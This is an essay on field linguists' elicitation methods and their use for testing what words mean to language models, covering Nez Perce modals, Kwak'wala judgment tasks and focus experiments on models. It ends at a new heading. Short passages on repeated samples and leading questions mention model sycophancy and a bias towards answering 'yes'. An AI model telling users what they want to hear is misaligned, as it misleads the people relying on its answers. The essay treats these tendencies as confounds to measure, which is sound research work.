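# Field linguists' elicitation methods as a way to find out what a language model's words mean

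## How field linguists separate candidate meanings

Field linguists study languages, often ones with few written records and no full dictionary, by working with the people who speak them. Semantic fieldwork is the part of this work that deals with meaning. *Semantic fieldwork* (Matthewson 2022) describes it as establishing generalizations about meaning through one-on-one or small-group sessions with speakers, and traces the practice back more than a century. The native speaker who answers the linguist's questions is called the consultant. The two usually share a second language, called the contact language, which they use for instructions, scene-setting and translations. Matthewson works this way on St'át'imcets and Gitksan, two Indigenous languages of British Columbia, with English as the contact language.

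A handful of examples fits more than one meaning. Captain Cook pointed to the ground on an island in the New Hebrides and heard the word *tanna*. He took it for the island's name, and the island still bears it. As Krifka recounts in *Varieties of semantic evidence*, the word means "earth". "The name of this island" and "earth" were both candidate meanings, hypotheses that fit the evidence Cook had. Philosophers call this condition underdetermination. More evidence might decide between the hypotheses, and pointing at the ground on a neighbouring island would have helped a great deal.

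Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini two elicitation tasks designed for human participants, to see whether a model could do some of the participants' work. The model substituted for human informants, and the object of study was still human language. Researchers can also use the same techniques to find out what a word means for the model itself, that is, which cases it applies the word to and on what basis.

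### Stimulus, task and response

Elicitation means collecting a speaker's responses to prompts or stimuli to study what the speaker knows of a language, called the target language, or how the speaker uses it. *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation* (Bohnemeyer 2011) divides every elicitation into a stimulus, a task and a response, and sorts the techniques by what the speaker receives and gives back. Many of its examples come from Yucatec, a Mayan language of Mexico. Bohnemeyer regards elicitation as a method of observation and reserves "experiment", in the narrow sense, for work that tests a hypothesis, though he grants that the distinction is blurred in practice. Matthewson's fieldwork uses the same techniques to test hypotheses about meaning, as linguists do when they separate candidate meanings.

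| Type | The consultant receives | The consultant gives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | target-language utterance | target-language utterance | Name things one can *hat* ("tear"): clothes, paper, a letter |
| II | contact-language utterance | target-language utterance | Translate "I have to go" |
| III | a scenario in words | target-language utterance | Say what you would say in that situation |
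| IV | picture, clip or object | target-language utterance | Look at a drawing and say where an object is |
| V | target-language utterance | judgment | Pablo interrupted Pedro's singing. Has Pedro sung? |
| VI | target-language utterance | paraphrase or scenario | Describe a situation in which you would say this |
| VII | target-language utterance | demonstration | Arrange a rope in the position the word describes |

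Types I to IV mostly lead from a meaning to an expression, and types V to VII from an expression to its meaning. Linguists mix them in practice. In a verification task, for instance, they give a speaker a video clip and a sentence and ask whether the sentence fits the clip.

Translation is the quickest of these methods and the easiest to misread. Consultants may copy the form of the English sentence along with its meaning, or understand the sentence differently from the linguist. Sometimes English doesn't make the distinction the linguist is looking for. In Krifka's example from Menominee, an Algonquian language, certain nouns take one prefix for an arbitrary owner and another for a specific third person. A linguist who relied only on English translations would never notice the difference.

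Paraphrases can fail to separate what a word means from what people happen to know about the thing it names. Bohnemeyer had Yucatec speakers play a game in which one defines a word and another guesses it. One speaker described a fruit that is planted in the field and sweet to eat. The other guessed banana, then correctly guessed jicama after hearing that it produces tubers. The definition worked because both players knew the local crops. Bohnemeyer therefore treats such folk definitions only as starting material for an analysis.

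He also proposes what he calls the Golden Rule of elicitation, that a response becomes a data point only after the linguist has established how the speaker understood the task and the stimulus, and how the speaker meant the response. Pictures need this check as much as sentences do. One drawing that Westerners read as a horse at full gallop looked to Arrernte children in central Australia like a dead horse lying in the dirt.

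### The case for asking

Field linguists ask speakers for judgments as well as recording them talking, because recorded speech doesn't show what people would have refused to say, and much of a word's meaning lies in what it excludes. Matthewson gave the standard version of this argument in 2004, in *On the methodology of semantic fieldwork*, and has since defended it against linguists who reject elicitation altogether. Suppose John and Mary are equally tall and taller than every other student. Competent English speakers deny that John is the tallest student, but as Krifka points out, a large collection of texts might never include a sentence that settles the matter.

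In the 2022 paper, Matthewson discusses evidentials, markers in many languages that show how the speaker came to know something. To find out whether an evidential can attach to a noun phrase, a linguist can build such a phrase, set up a suitable scene and ask a speaker about it. Matthewson compares relying only on collected texts to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall. The linguist may happen to find an example, but without one can't be sure that the combination is impossible, since its absence may be accidental.

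The typologist Alexandra Aikhenvald holds that elicitation produces artificial results and tempts linguists to read English categories into other languages. The worry about translation is fair. Matthewson shares it, and treats a translation as a clue to the analysis, never as its result. But texts alone can't provide good negative evidence for a small language, because nobody can gather a corpus large enough for a form's absence to be informative. Texts are still useful as a source of hypotheses.

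For Matthewson, translations are only clues, and the main evidence comes from speakers' judgments about sentences in contexts. A truth-value judgment is a speaker's verdict on whether a sentence is true in a described situation. A felicity judgment is a verdict on whether the sentence is appropriate there, true or not. Erlewine and Kotek (2014), in *Language reports*, condense the 2004 argument into two principles: if a speaker accepts a sentence in a context, the sentence is true in that context; and if a sentence is false in a context, speakers will reject it. The two principles are equivalent, and neither lets the linguist conclude that a rejected sentence is false, because people also reject true sentences that sound odd. To distinguish these cases, the linguist can ask whether someone who said the sentence would seem to be lying or mistaken, or just saying something odd.

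Bohnemeyer wanted to know whether a Yucatec verb meaning roughly "ascend" requires the thing that ascends to move. He tested the sentence "the marble went up the plank" with a clip in which the plank moves instead. The sentence ordinarily suggests that the marble moved, and it suits the clip only once the context has removed that suggestion, for example by mentioning first that the plank moved. A linguist who took a bare "no" at face value would have wrongly concluded that the verb itself requires the marble to move.

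Acceptance is not fully reliable either, so the principle is better read as a strong tendency than as a law. Krifka notes that people give positive answers more quickly and easily than negative ones, and Majid (2012), in *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, cites evidence that repeated questioning makes speakers accept sentences they had earlier rejected.

Field linguists control such judgments by changing one thing at a time. In one Gitksan study that Matthewson describes, the context was a potluck dinner to which nobody had yet offered to bring fry bread. The consultant heard two ways of saying "I will bring it". The plain future worked as an offer, but the consultant explained that the progressive future only announced that you were going to bring the bread. Other designs keep the sentence the same and vary the context. In either design, a complete piece of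 data in Matthewson's sense consists of the expression, the context, a native speaker's response to a stated task, and information about the speaker.

### The logic of contrast

Yucatec has a compound verb, *túup+ùust*, built from "extinguish" and "blow". Someone who hears it when people blow out candles will gloss it as "blow out" (M₁). Another candidate meaning is "blow at something in the manner of putting it out", whether or not it goes out (M₂).

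A candidate meaning of this kind works like a function. It takes a context and returns a verdict, true or false, on a sentence containing the word. If somebody blows and the flame dies, M₁ and M₂ both return "true". If nobody blows at all, both return "false". They part ways only where somebody blows and the flame survives, which M₁ makes false and M₂ makes true. The contexts worth a linguist's time are the members of the set

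D(M₁, M₂) = { c : M₁(c) ≠ M₂(c) }

and any member of it is a discriminating context. Bohnemeyer reached one by way of a contradiction test. He put together a sentence meaning "she extinguish-blew the candle, but it didn't go out". If M₁ were right the sentence would contradict itself, and consultants did not find it contradictory. So M₂ survives and M₁ does not. Everyday life is full of candles that go out when blown on, and examples of that sort could have piled up for years without correcting the gloss.

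Majid's example of a number marker shows the same thing with more than two candidate meanings. Some languages have a "paucal" form, used for a few items. It might mean exactly four, or anything from three to six, or it might include two. Four objects fit all of these meanings, so a linguist can tell them apart only by using pictures of other quantities, such as two, three, five and seven.

When D(M₁, M₂) is empty, no number of truth judgments can separate the candidates. The famous example is W. V. Quine's invented word *gavagai*, uttered as a rabbit runs by, whose rival interpretations may agree on all the evidence. A more ordinary example is "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty", which are true in exactly the same situations. Most people still feel a difference in sense, so a linguist has to look for it in felicity or in the other words each expression occurs with. In other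 cases, discriminating contexts exist but nobody can stage them yet. Krifka borrows Nelson Goodman's adjective *grue*, which applies to green things until the year 2100 and to blue things afterwards. Pointing at things before 2100 cannot distinguish *grue* from *green*, but a consultant could judge a scene described in words and dated 2101. This is one reason linguists ask about imaginary situations.

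Consultants make mistakes, so one verdict rarely settles which meaning is right. Suppose a linguist starts out undecided between M₁ and M₂, and the consultant gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The linguist describes the case where the flame survives, and the consultant accepts the sentence. That response has a probability of 0.9 under M₂ and 0.1 under M₁, so the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of M₂. A second, independent acceptance in another context where only M₂ makes the sentence true raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If the consultant rejects the sentence the second time, the odds return to even. If the flame goes out in the story, acceptance has a probability of 0.9 under both candidates, so the odds stay the same however many such judgments the linguist collects.

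A consultant may make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose the consultant accepts a false sentence 5% of the time but rejects a true one 30% of the time because it sounds strange. Then an acceptance favours M₂ by 0.70/0.05, or 14 to 1, while a rejection favours M₁ by 0.95/0.30, or about 3 to 1. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much Matthewson's advice to be wary of rejections can matter.

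Fieldworkers need independent answers, because a consultant who misheard the story will make the same mistake when the question is repeated. They therefore vary the scene and the wording, return to the question on another day, and consult someone else where they can.

### What a language model offers

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training enables the model to answer questions and follow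 instructions. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

The most familiar evidence from a language model is its answers to prompts. A researcher can describe a candle that kept burning after Ana blew at it, then ask whether "Ana blew out the candle" is true. This is Bohnemeyer's type V with a model as the consultant, and the Golden Rule is especially relevant here. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin 2025) collects cases in which trivial changes of spacing, punctuation or the order of examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. If a model's judgment about the candle sentence changed with the labels in this way, it would hardly be evidence about what "blow out" means to the model.

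Researchers can use string probabilities without asking the model a question. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability the model assigns to a whole sentence or continuation. A researcher can then compare how probable "but it kept burning" is after "Ana blew out the candle" and after "Ana blew at the candle". If the model treats going out as part of the meaning of "blow out", the continuation should be less probable after the first sentence. However, these probabilities reflect what people tend to write, which is only loosely tied to what is true. Long sentences and rare words also get low probabilities whatever they mean, so the comparison needs minimal pairs, as fieldwork does.

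A researcher with access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these activations. For example, a researcher could collect one layer's activations from many candle stories, label each story by whether the flame went out, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe works on stories it wasn't trained on, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it to produce its verdict.

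To find out which internal state guides a model's use of a word, the researcher needs to intervene by changing the activations during a run. In activation patching, one copies activations from the run on a story where the flame dies into the run on a story where it survives, and checks whether the verdict on "blew out" flips. In ablation, one removes a component and checks what stops working. In a companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin requires such causal evidence from anyone who presents a model as an account of how human minds work, but not from someone who only describes its behaviour. A claim about which internal state guides a model's use of a word is closer to the first case.

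### Repeated samples

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, a researcher can submit one prompt a hundred times and receive a hundred answers. Together, these may be no stronger evidence than a single answer. Suppose the 10% chance of error lies in the prompt, so that one wording in ten misleads the model every time. A hundred acceptances then have a probability of 0.9 under M₂ and 0.1 under M₁, so they multiply the odds by 9 only once, and the odds are still 9 to 1. Repeating the prompt shows how consistently the model responds to it, but not whether the prompt conveyed the scene.

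Real errors are partly shared, and statisticians can measure to what extent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, gathered 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25.2 − 1) × 0.171, or a little over 5, so the responses were equivalent to roughly 1,716 independent ones. Without the correction, the confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects remained after the correction. But the responses came from eight model variants under three conditions, and repeated responses from one model under one condition would probably be more strongly correlated.

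Treating such answers as separate observations is a mistake Lin calls pseudoreplication. Two human consultants learned their language in different homes from different people, whereas two samples from one model come from the same weights. Answers within a conversation are even less independent, because earlier responses affect later prompts (*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, 2026). The field linguist's habits of starting fresh conversations, rewording questions and, above all, finding new discriminating contexts help here too. Trying a second model also helps, but less than consulting a second person, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

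### Concept, extension and reference

Verdicts about a word can be evidence for several things that are all called "meaning" in everyday speech. The word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Majid's stimulus sets, such as the classic colour chips, map the extension directly by having speakers name each item. A concept is whatever in a speaker or model sorts the cases and guides its use of the word. The linguist infers the concept from the pattern of sorting, since nobody observes it. Bohnemeyer compares this to how a child learns to talk, except that the linguist can ask for corrections. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for in the world, according to the public language.

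The concept a person associates with a word can differ from the word's extension. On Cook's first voyage, the naturalist Joseph Banks saw hopping animals in Australia and recorded the local Guugu Yimidhirr word as *kangaroo*. According to Krifka, *gangurru* applies only to one large black species, but Banks's concept covered the whole family of animals. Anyone who had tested Banks with pictures would have learned a good deal about his concept but got the wrong extension for the Guugu Yimidhirr word.

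Consultants are normally a reliable guide to the public language because they belong to the community that speaks it. A language model learned from that community's writing but isn't an ordinary member of it, so we need a separate argument to get from the model's concept to what the word refers to.

In other respects a model is a useful consultant. It can complete, translate, judge and paraphrase sentences and invent scenarios, and many models also accept pictures. It doesn't tire, and starting a new conversation can remove the effect of earlier questions, which is impossible with a human consultant. However, it can't act out a verb, and it has no gestures or facial expressions to help a linguist interpret its answers. Matthewson observes that the same words may be an emphatic rejection from one consultant and a marginal acceptance from another, and that a fieldworker can tell which is meant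 from tone, gesture and long acquaintance with the consultant.

A model's training text may also include dictionaries, semantics textbooks and the test sentences a researcher plans to use. Lin lists this form of contamination among the threats to such studies. When asked about "blow out", the model may reproduce a definition without applying it. New scenes that no textbook contains offer some protection. A fieldworker who suspects that a human consultant is reciting can only ask a better question, but a researcher can also examine a model's activations.

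## Judgments in context: a Nez Perce modal and focus in language models

English has separate words for what someone is allowed to do and what they are required to do, so "You may leave" is a weaker claim than "You must leave". Linguists call these words modals, and usually analyse sentences containing them as claims about possible worlds, meaning ways things could be. By Newkirk (2022)'s definitions, "can p" is true if p holds in at least one accessible world, and "must p" is true if p holds in all of them. Which worlds are accessible depends on the kind of modality. They are the worlds in which everyone obeys the rules when the topic is rules, and the worlds that fit what the speaker knows when the topic is evidence.

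An English modal fixes the strength of a claim but often leaves its kind open. "He must be in the office" can be a guess based on the light in his window or a statement of his duties. In 2008 Hotze Rullmann, Lisa Matthewson and Henry Davis reported that modals in St'át'imcets fix the kind of claim and leave its strength to context. Matthewson (2010), in *Cross-linguistic variation in modality systems*, illustrates this with two sentences. One can mean that Philomena must be in her house or that she might be, but only as a conclusion from evidence. The other can tell a woman that she must see her husband now or that she may, but only as a statement of what is required or permitted.

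### Two candidate meanings for *o'qa*

Nez Perce is a Sahaptian language of the Columbia River plateau in the northwestern United States. It had about 30 speakers when *Modals without scales* (Deal 2011) described its verb suffix *o'qa*, based mostly on work with four of them between 2007 and 2010. In one of Deal's contexts, someone helping a friend prepare for a camping trip hands over two blankets and says a sentence with *o'qa*. Consultants accepted both "You can take these two blankets" and "You should take these two blankets" as translations, and said such pairs "mean the same thing". When translating from English, they used *o'qa* for both "The cat can catch mice" and "We have to get home before it gets dark".

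The suffix could have variable strength, expressing possibility in some contexts and necessity in others. Or it could always mean possibility, like "can", and speakers could use it in "must" situations because anything the rules require is also allowed.

If the Nez Perce modal expresses plain possibility, an account of it must also explain why English speakers don't use "can" for necessity too. "You can leave" is true but misleading when said to someone who must leave, because the listener assumes that the speaker would have said "must" if it applied. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. The same kind of inference leads people from "Some students passed" to "Not all of them did". Deal imagines a variety of English that has "some" but no "all". Its speakers would say "Some students passed" even when every student had, because they have no stronger word. A visiting linguist would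 probably report that "some" can mean "all" there. Yet "It's false that some students passed" would still mean that nobody passed.

The table shows how each candidate predicts a consultant will judge "you go-*o'qa*" and its negation, assuming that consultants accept a sentence if it is true on any of its readings.

| Situation | Plain sentence, plain possibility | Plain sentence, variable strength | Negated sentence, plain possibility | Negated sentence, variable strength |
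|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going is required | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Going is allowed but not required | accept | accept | **reject** | **accept** |
| Going is forbidden | reject | reject | accept | accept |

The candidate meanings give the plain sentence the same truth value in every row, so plain sentences can't distinguish them. The negated sentence can, when going is optional. If *o'qa* can mean "must", the negated sentence can mean "you don't have to go", which is true in that case. If *o'qa* only means "can", the negated sentence means "you can't go", which is false.

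A plain possibility meaning for *o'qa* explains the "must" translations only if Nez Perce has no stronger word that a speaker could have used instead. Deal therefore went through the language's other modal expressions, none of which is a stronger version of *o'qa*. The particles for "maybe" and "surely" are used for judgments based on evidence, and consultants reject *o'qa* for these. When Deal used *o'qa* to say that a cat might like dog food, a consultant objected, "You don't know that for a fact." Another suffix, which forms words like "edible", also expresses possibility. An older suffix, *'ax̂*, seems interchangeable with *o'qa*, and a 1914 translation of parts of the Bible sometimes gives *o'qa* forms in footnotes as alternatives to *'ax̂* forms.

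### The verdicts

For the decisive test, Deal described someone who thinks they have to leave and a speaker who wants to tell them they don't. The consultant rejected the negated *o'qa* sentence, saying, "That's a different conversation, not this one." The negated sentence also failed in a context where the speaker hands over a card and wants to say "You don't have to remember my number".

The consultant explained the first rejection by saying that the sentence means "you can't go", which is false of someone who is free to go or stay. Without this explanation, the rejection could have meant only that the sentence sounded odd.

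The test also depends on the negation applying to the modal. If *o'qa* were outside the negation, the sentence would mean "you may stay" even if the suffix expressed only possibility, and the consultant should have accepted it. Deal therefore checked which parts of a sentence negation applies to. The Nez Perce word for "not" always comes before the verb, and an indefinite pronoun can mean "anything", as in "I didn't eat anything", only when it follows that word. Negation seems to apply to what comes after it, including the verb and its suffix.

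Phrases with "all" and if-clauses give the same result without negation. "All the food they can eat" includes all the food they should eat, so after "all" the possibility claim is no longer the weaker one. Roughly the same reasoning applies to if-clauses.

| Position of *o'qa* | Consultants accepted | Consultants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "They are throwing away a lot of food that they eat-*o'qa*" | "could eat"; "should eat" | |
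| "They are throwing away all the food that they eat-*o'qa*" | "could eat" | "should eat" |
| After an if-clause: "If he has an injured leg, the doctor see-*o'qa* him" | "needs to see him" | |
| Inside an if-clause: "If the doctor see-*o'qa* him" | "can see him" | "needs to see him" |

The clause about the doctor is word for word the same in both places. A suffix of variable strength should have kept its "must" reading in all four rows, but *o'qa* loses it exactly where we would expect if the suffix only expressed possibility. Even in simple sentences, consultants tended to interpret *o'qa* as possibility. When Deal offered an *o'qa* sentence for "According to the rules, I should leave", one replied, "It's just saying I could go out."

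This doesn't settle the meaning of the St'át'imcets modals. Rullmann and colleagues analyse them as "must" with an adjustable range. Suppose the rules allow four courses of events, and you leave in two of them. "You must leave" is false if all four count, but true if the context narrows attention to those two. An adjustable "must" should stay flexible under negation, unlike *o'qa*. However, Rullmann and colleagues had trouble testing this, partly because St'át'imcets grammar restricts the sentences the test needs. Deal instead points out that St'át'imcets speakers favour the strong reading of their modals, while Nez Perce speakers favour the weak reading of theirs. A preference is less conclusive evidence than outright rejection of a sentence, but it suggests that the pattern the two languages share in simple sentences may come from basically strong modals in St'át'imcets and basically weak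 ones in Nez Perce.

A contradiction test can also reveal a weak reading. *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork* (Abramovitz and Močnik 2023) examines *ivək*, a verb in Koryak, a language of northeastern Russia. Its translations range from "say" and "think" to "allow for the possibility". A Koryak sentence saying that a man *ivək* that it is raining and *ivək* that it isn't is acceptable, but the same sentence with the verb for "believe" is not. The test therefore shows that *ivək* has a weak reading, but it can't show that the verb also has a strong one, since a verb that only meant "allow for the possibility" would pass too.

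### When a translation counts as equivalent

Fieldworkers often assume that a consultant's translation means the same as the original sentence. Deal (2015), in *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork*, treats this as one of two working hypotheses for interpreting field data. The other is that, in a given context, speakers accept sentences expressing the same propositions whatever language they are speaking. Deal finds both highly useful but warns against following either blindly, because what is possible and practical to convey differs between languages.

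*O'qa* is an exception to both. The Nez Perce translation of "We have to get home before it gets dark" uses *o'qa*, a suffix that means "can", so it is weaker than the original. And when going is required, an English speaker would avoid "You can go" because "must" is available, while a Nez Perce speaker, who has no such alternative, may accept a sentence that expresses the same proposition. Treating a translation as equivalent is therefore safer if the two languages offer similar alternatives and the two sentences still match when both are negated or put in an if-clause.

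Deal's consultants paraphrased when *o'qa* didn't fit. "You don't have to go" became "They are not making you go", which adds people who might have used force. "If I have to go in, I will" became "If the rule says, Enter!, then I will enter." For "I have to drink water", two consultants said that they could drink only water, which strictly speaking doesn't oblige anyone to drink. Nez Perce can't use "can" and "not" to say "you are allowed not to go", which is logically equivalent to "you don't have to go", because negation has to apply to the verb and its suffix together. Deal concludes that the language probably has no exact equivalent of "You don't have to go", contrary to the view that every language can express every proposition.

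The same caution applies to a language model's translations. If a model translates *o'qa* as "must" in one sentence, that is no evidence that it treats the two as synonyms.

### The language of the context and the wording of the task

The way a linguist sets up a question may also lead a consultant to give a misleading verdict. AnderBois and Henderson (2013), in *Linguistically establishing discourse context*, examine the choice of language for describing the scene. In Yucatec Maya, "I think it's going to rain" can be said with or without the marker *-e'* after "I think". Speakers asked to translate the Spanish sentence produced both forms about equally often, and earlier linguists had treated the difference as free variation. AnderBois suspected that *-e'* pushes "I think" into the background, making the sentence an answer about the weather, while the form without it is about the speaker's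 opinion.

To test this, AnderBois asked seven bilingual students which form best answered "Is it going to rain?" and which best answered "Do you think it's going to rain?". The students were nearly unanimous and chose as predicted. AnderBois asked the questions in Spanish because a Maya question about what someone thinks must contain one of the two forms. The context would then have included a form whose meaning was unknown, and a student might have just repeated it.

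But Spanish isn't always the better choice. Henderson worked with a Kaqchikel speaker in Guatemala who disliked using Spanish so much that she turned away from a visitor who addressed her in it. AnderBois and Henderson offer no general rule and ask only that researchers report which language they used for the context and why.

The wording of the task can matter just as much. The Koryak consultants were uncomfortable judging sentences in contexts, so Abramovitz and Močnik gave them a Koryak sentence and a Russian one. They asked whether the first could express the same "thought" as the second in a certain situation. This produced consistent answers, including negative ones. When they asked about "meaning" instead, speakers tended to translate word for word.

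*The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks* (Sardinha, 2022) describes how a sensible procedure went wrong in a study of two ways of marking the object of a verb in Kwak'wala, a language of coastal British Columbia. After a consultant translated an English sentence, Sardinha swapped one marker for the other, read the new sentence back and asked whether it still fitted the scene. This worked well with "Katie is putting the hat away", where the consultant rejected the new sentence because it meant that Katie was using the hat to put the hat away.

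Four consultants did the task. Two accepted some altered sentences and rejected others, in line with how they spoke. The other two came to accept nearly all of them, including a marker after "afraid" that neither had been heard to use there. One of these two first rejected a sentence, remarking that "some people might be different", but later in the same session called the altered version the proper one and her own version deficient. The other said of the marker she had been using, "I just use it too much."

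All four consultants had worked with Sardinha for at least five years and knew both translation and judgment tasks. Sardinha thinks the problem was combining the two, because speakers may conclude that something is wrong with their sentences if a linguist who also talks to other speakers keeps changing them. She also suspects that her own phrasing may have made the task sound like a test of correct Kwak'wala. For example, she called a consultant "the expert" and said that forms the consultant wouldn't use would go down as "not good". She recommends telling consultants beforehand that the changes are the linguist's own and may make no sense, or collecting translations and judgments in separate sessions.

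### Focus in language models

Researchers have also applied the basic design, in which a pair of sentences is judged against a context, to language models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used it to test whether models are sensitive to focus, the stress that picks out one part of a sentence. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, though the words are the same.

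Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs by hand. Besides "only", they cover "too", adverbs such as "usually", answers to questions, and two kinds of contrast. Each pair appeared in eight versions, with a different kind of formatting, such as capitals, bold or italics, in place of stress, for a total of 2,256 test pairs. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 600 million and 35 billion weights.

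Each model faced the pairs in three ways. For string probability, Pasternak gave the model the context and compared the probabilities of the two sentences as continuations. In the forced choice, the model saw both sentences, labelled A and B, and had to say which was better in the context. It saw every pair in both orders, so that a liking for the letter A would cancel out. In the yes/no task, it saw one sentence at a time and had to say whether it was acceptable. A yes/no pair counted as correct if

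log P(yes | good) + log P(no | bad) > log P(yes | bad) + log P(no | good)

where "good" is the sentence that fits the context. This is a generous rule. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.90 for the bad one would normally accept both, but it gets the pair right, because 0.95 × 0.10 is larger than 0.90 × 0.05. A fieldworker would have recorded two acceptances.

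String probability scored above chance (50%) in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones it also did better than both forced-choice and yes/no questions. Forced choice improved with model size and produced the three best results in the study: 95.3% and 91.7% for the largest Gemma model under two wordings of the prompt, and 91.3% for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights. Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice, despite the generous scoring.

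To check that the models were using the contexts, Pasternak reran every item without its context. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some of the good sentences must have been more natural on their own, but the scores with contexts were much higher.

Some contexts were less specific than a fieldworker would like. In one, a pub serves drinks only at the bar, which makes "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" true. But the pub might also serve food there, so "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" is unsupported rather than false. For some models, Pasternak also tried contexts that contradicted the bad sentence, but the results were worse, which Pasternak attributes to the more complicated descriptions. Pasternak also asked only which sentence was "better" or whether one was "acceptable", which did not separate truth from felicity.

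According to Pasternak, forced choice succeeded because it puts the formatting in the prompt. None of the contexts contained words in bold or capitals. This avoids the copying that worried AnderBois and Henderson, but it also gives the model no reason to expect formatting in the sentences that follow. A model that rarely produces unrequested formatting will give both sentences low probabilities, for reasons unrelated to focus, which makes comparing those probabilities noisy.

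If that is right, stranger markers should lower the accuracy of string probability more than that of forced choice. In a second experiment, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with ten random strings of punctuation, so that the stressed word in one sentence became "$:#swam#:$". String probability still beat chance in every model, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a few formatting conventions. But its accuracy fell further than that of forced choice, even after Pasternak adjusted for its often higher starting accuracy. Forced choice did significantly better in twelve cases, up from five in the first experiment.

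Yes/no answers fell roughly to chance even though those prompts also contained the markers, so having them in the input can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the two sentences side by side probably helps a lot, as Pasternak also suspects. The AnderBois study found something similar in people. When the students judged each Maya sentence separately, some accepted both forms whatever the question, but nearly all agreed on which was best.

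However, forced choice ranks two sentences without showing whether either is acceptable. Deal needed to know that consultants would accept *o'qa* where English has "must" and would reject its negation outright where going was optional, and a ranking could not have shown either.

### A choice inside real dialogue

A researcher can also have a model choose between words without asking for a judgment. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) developed such a method in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* to compare models with two-year-olds, who can't reliably say whether a sentence is acceptable. In recordings of 12 English-speaking children talking with their mothers, they found the places where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun. They gave each model the conversation up to that point and compared the probability it assigned to the child's sentence with "the" and with "a".

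The earlier conversation often makes either "a" or "the" a much better choice. After "Have you ever had an itch?", a child answered, "That's the itch over there." After "I'll make you a gate", another child said, "Found a gate." Swapping the articles would leave both answers grammatical but odd. The researchers measured how often speakers change the article when they repeat the other person's noun, and how freely they use both articles with the same nouns. They compared the results with benchmarks from human speech. Of 45 models, none that had trained on about as much language as a child hears met both benchmarks, but two that had trained on far more did.

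This avoids the labels and instructions that can distort a prompted judgment, and it uses contexts that real people produced. A model could match the human rate of switching but switch in the wrong places, so the researchers also report how often its preferred article agrees with the child's. The method would suit modals too, because "can" and "must" can fill the same position in a sentence. Like any recorded speech, though, the conversations may seldom contain a discriminating context.

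### When the measures disagree

When a model picks the right sentence in a forced choice but gives the wrong one a higher string probability, it is unclear which result counts as its judgment. One answer favours probability, because it comes directly from what the model does when it writes. Pasternak discusses a 2025 study by Song, Hu and Mahowald that looked for signs that models use the knowledge behind their string probabilities when they judge sentences, and found none. On a strict reading, a model's verdicts on grammar would then be facts it has picked up, like a bread recipe. Pasternak prefers to compare prompting with comprehension and string probability with production, and considers both methods necessary. Song and colleagues' conclusion also rests on a failure to find an effect.

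The comparison with comprehension is reasonable, since people understand many words that they never use, but it shouldn't be used to excuse every disagreement. Sardinha's two consultants also said one thing and accepted another, and in that case the error was in their judgments. Sardinha could tell because their remarks revealed what had changed. Pasternak's second experiment serves a similar purpose for models by making the suspected cause worse and checking which measure deteriorates.

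Until someone has found the cause in this way, a success is more informative than a failure. Small models fail at forced choice on distinctions that their string probabilities reflect, and some larger models do much better when asked than their probabilities would suggest. A model that passes either test, with a control for the missing context, is sensitive to the distinction, but one that fails a single test may only have had trouble with that test. If a model still passes one and fails the other after such checks, the researcher should report both results, because different states may guide how the model reads the word and how it writes it.

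### Leading questions

Consultants sometimes agree to a suggested meaning that they don't actually accept. Deal was discussing a woman's rule about dogs with a consultant, who had translated an *o'qa* sentence as "It can stay outside". Deal asked whether the sentence could also mean "it has to stay outside", and the consultant answered, "Uh-huh." Taken alone, that would be evidence for a "must" reading. Deal then asked whether the sentence meant that staying outside was okay or that it had to happen. The consultant explained that the woman did have such a rule, but that the sentence meant only that the dog can stay outside.

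Models also agree too readily. Pasternak cites a 2023 study by Dentella, Günther and Leivada that found a bias towards "yes" in three language models, and sycophancy is a related tendency. Such a model's answers can look just like those of the two Kwak'wala speakers, who agreed more and more during a session as they lost confidence in their own speech. But when a model says "yes" to a single question in a new conversation, no earlier questioning could have caused it, so the bias must come from its training or from the wording of the prompt. If the bias is constant, a researcher can remove it by comparing answers to good and bad sentences, as Pasternak's scoring does.

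Agreement that grows during a conversation is closer to the Kwak'wala case. A researcher could ask a model for a series of sentences, alter each one and ask whether the new version is acceptable, then ask the same questions in separate conversations. If acceptance rises only in the long conversation, the procedure is affecting the model's judgments. The cause would remain uncertain, because a model that writes "your version is better than mine" may be repeating a polite formula. Deal's follow-up question is still worth asking, but the model's explanation needs its own test. One such test is a new scene in which the dog is allowed outside but doesn't have to stay there.

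## Definition and use: what a model says a word means and how it applies it

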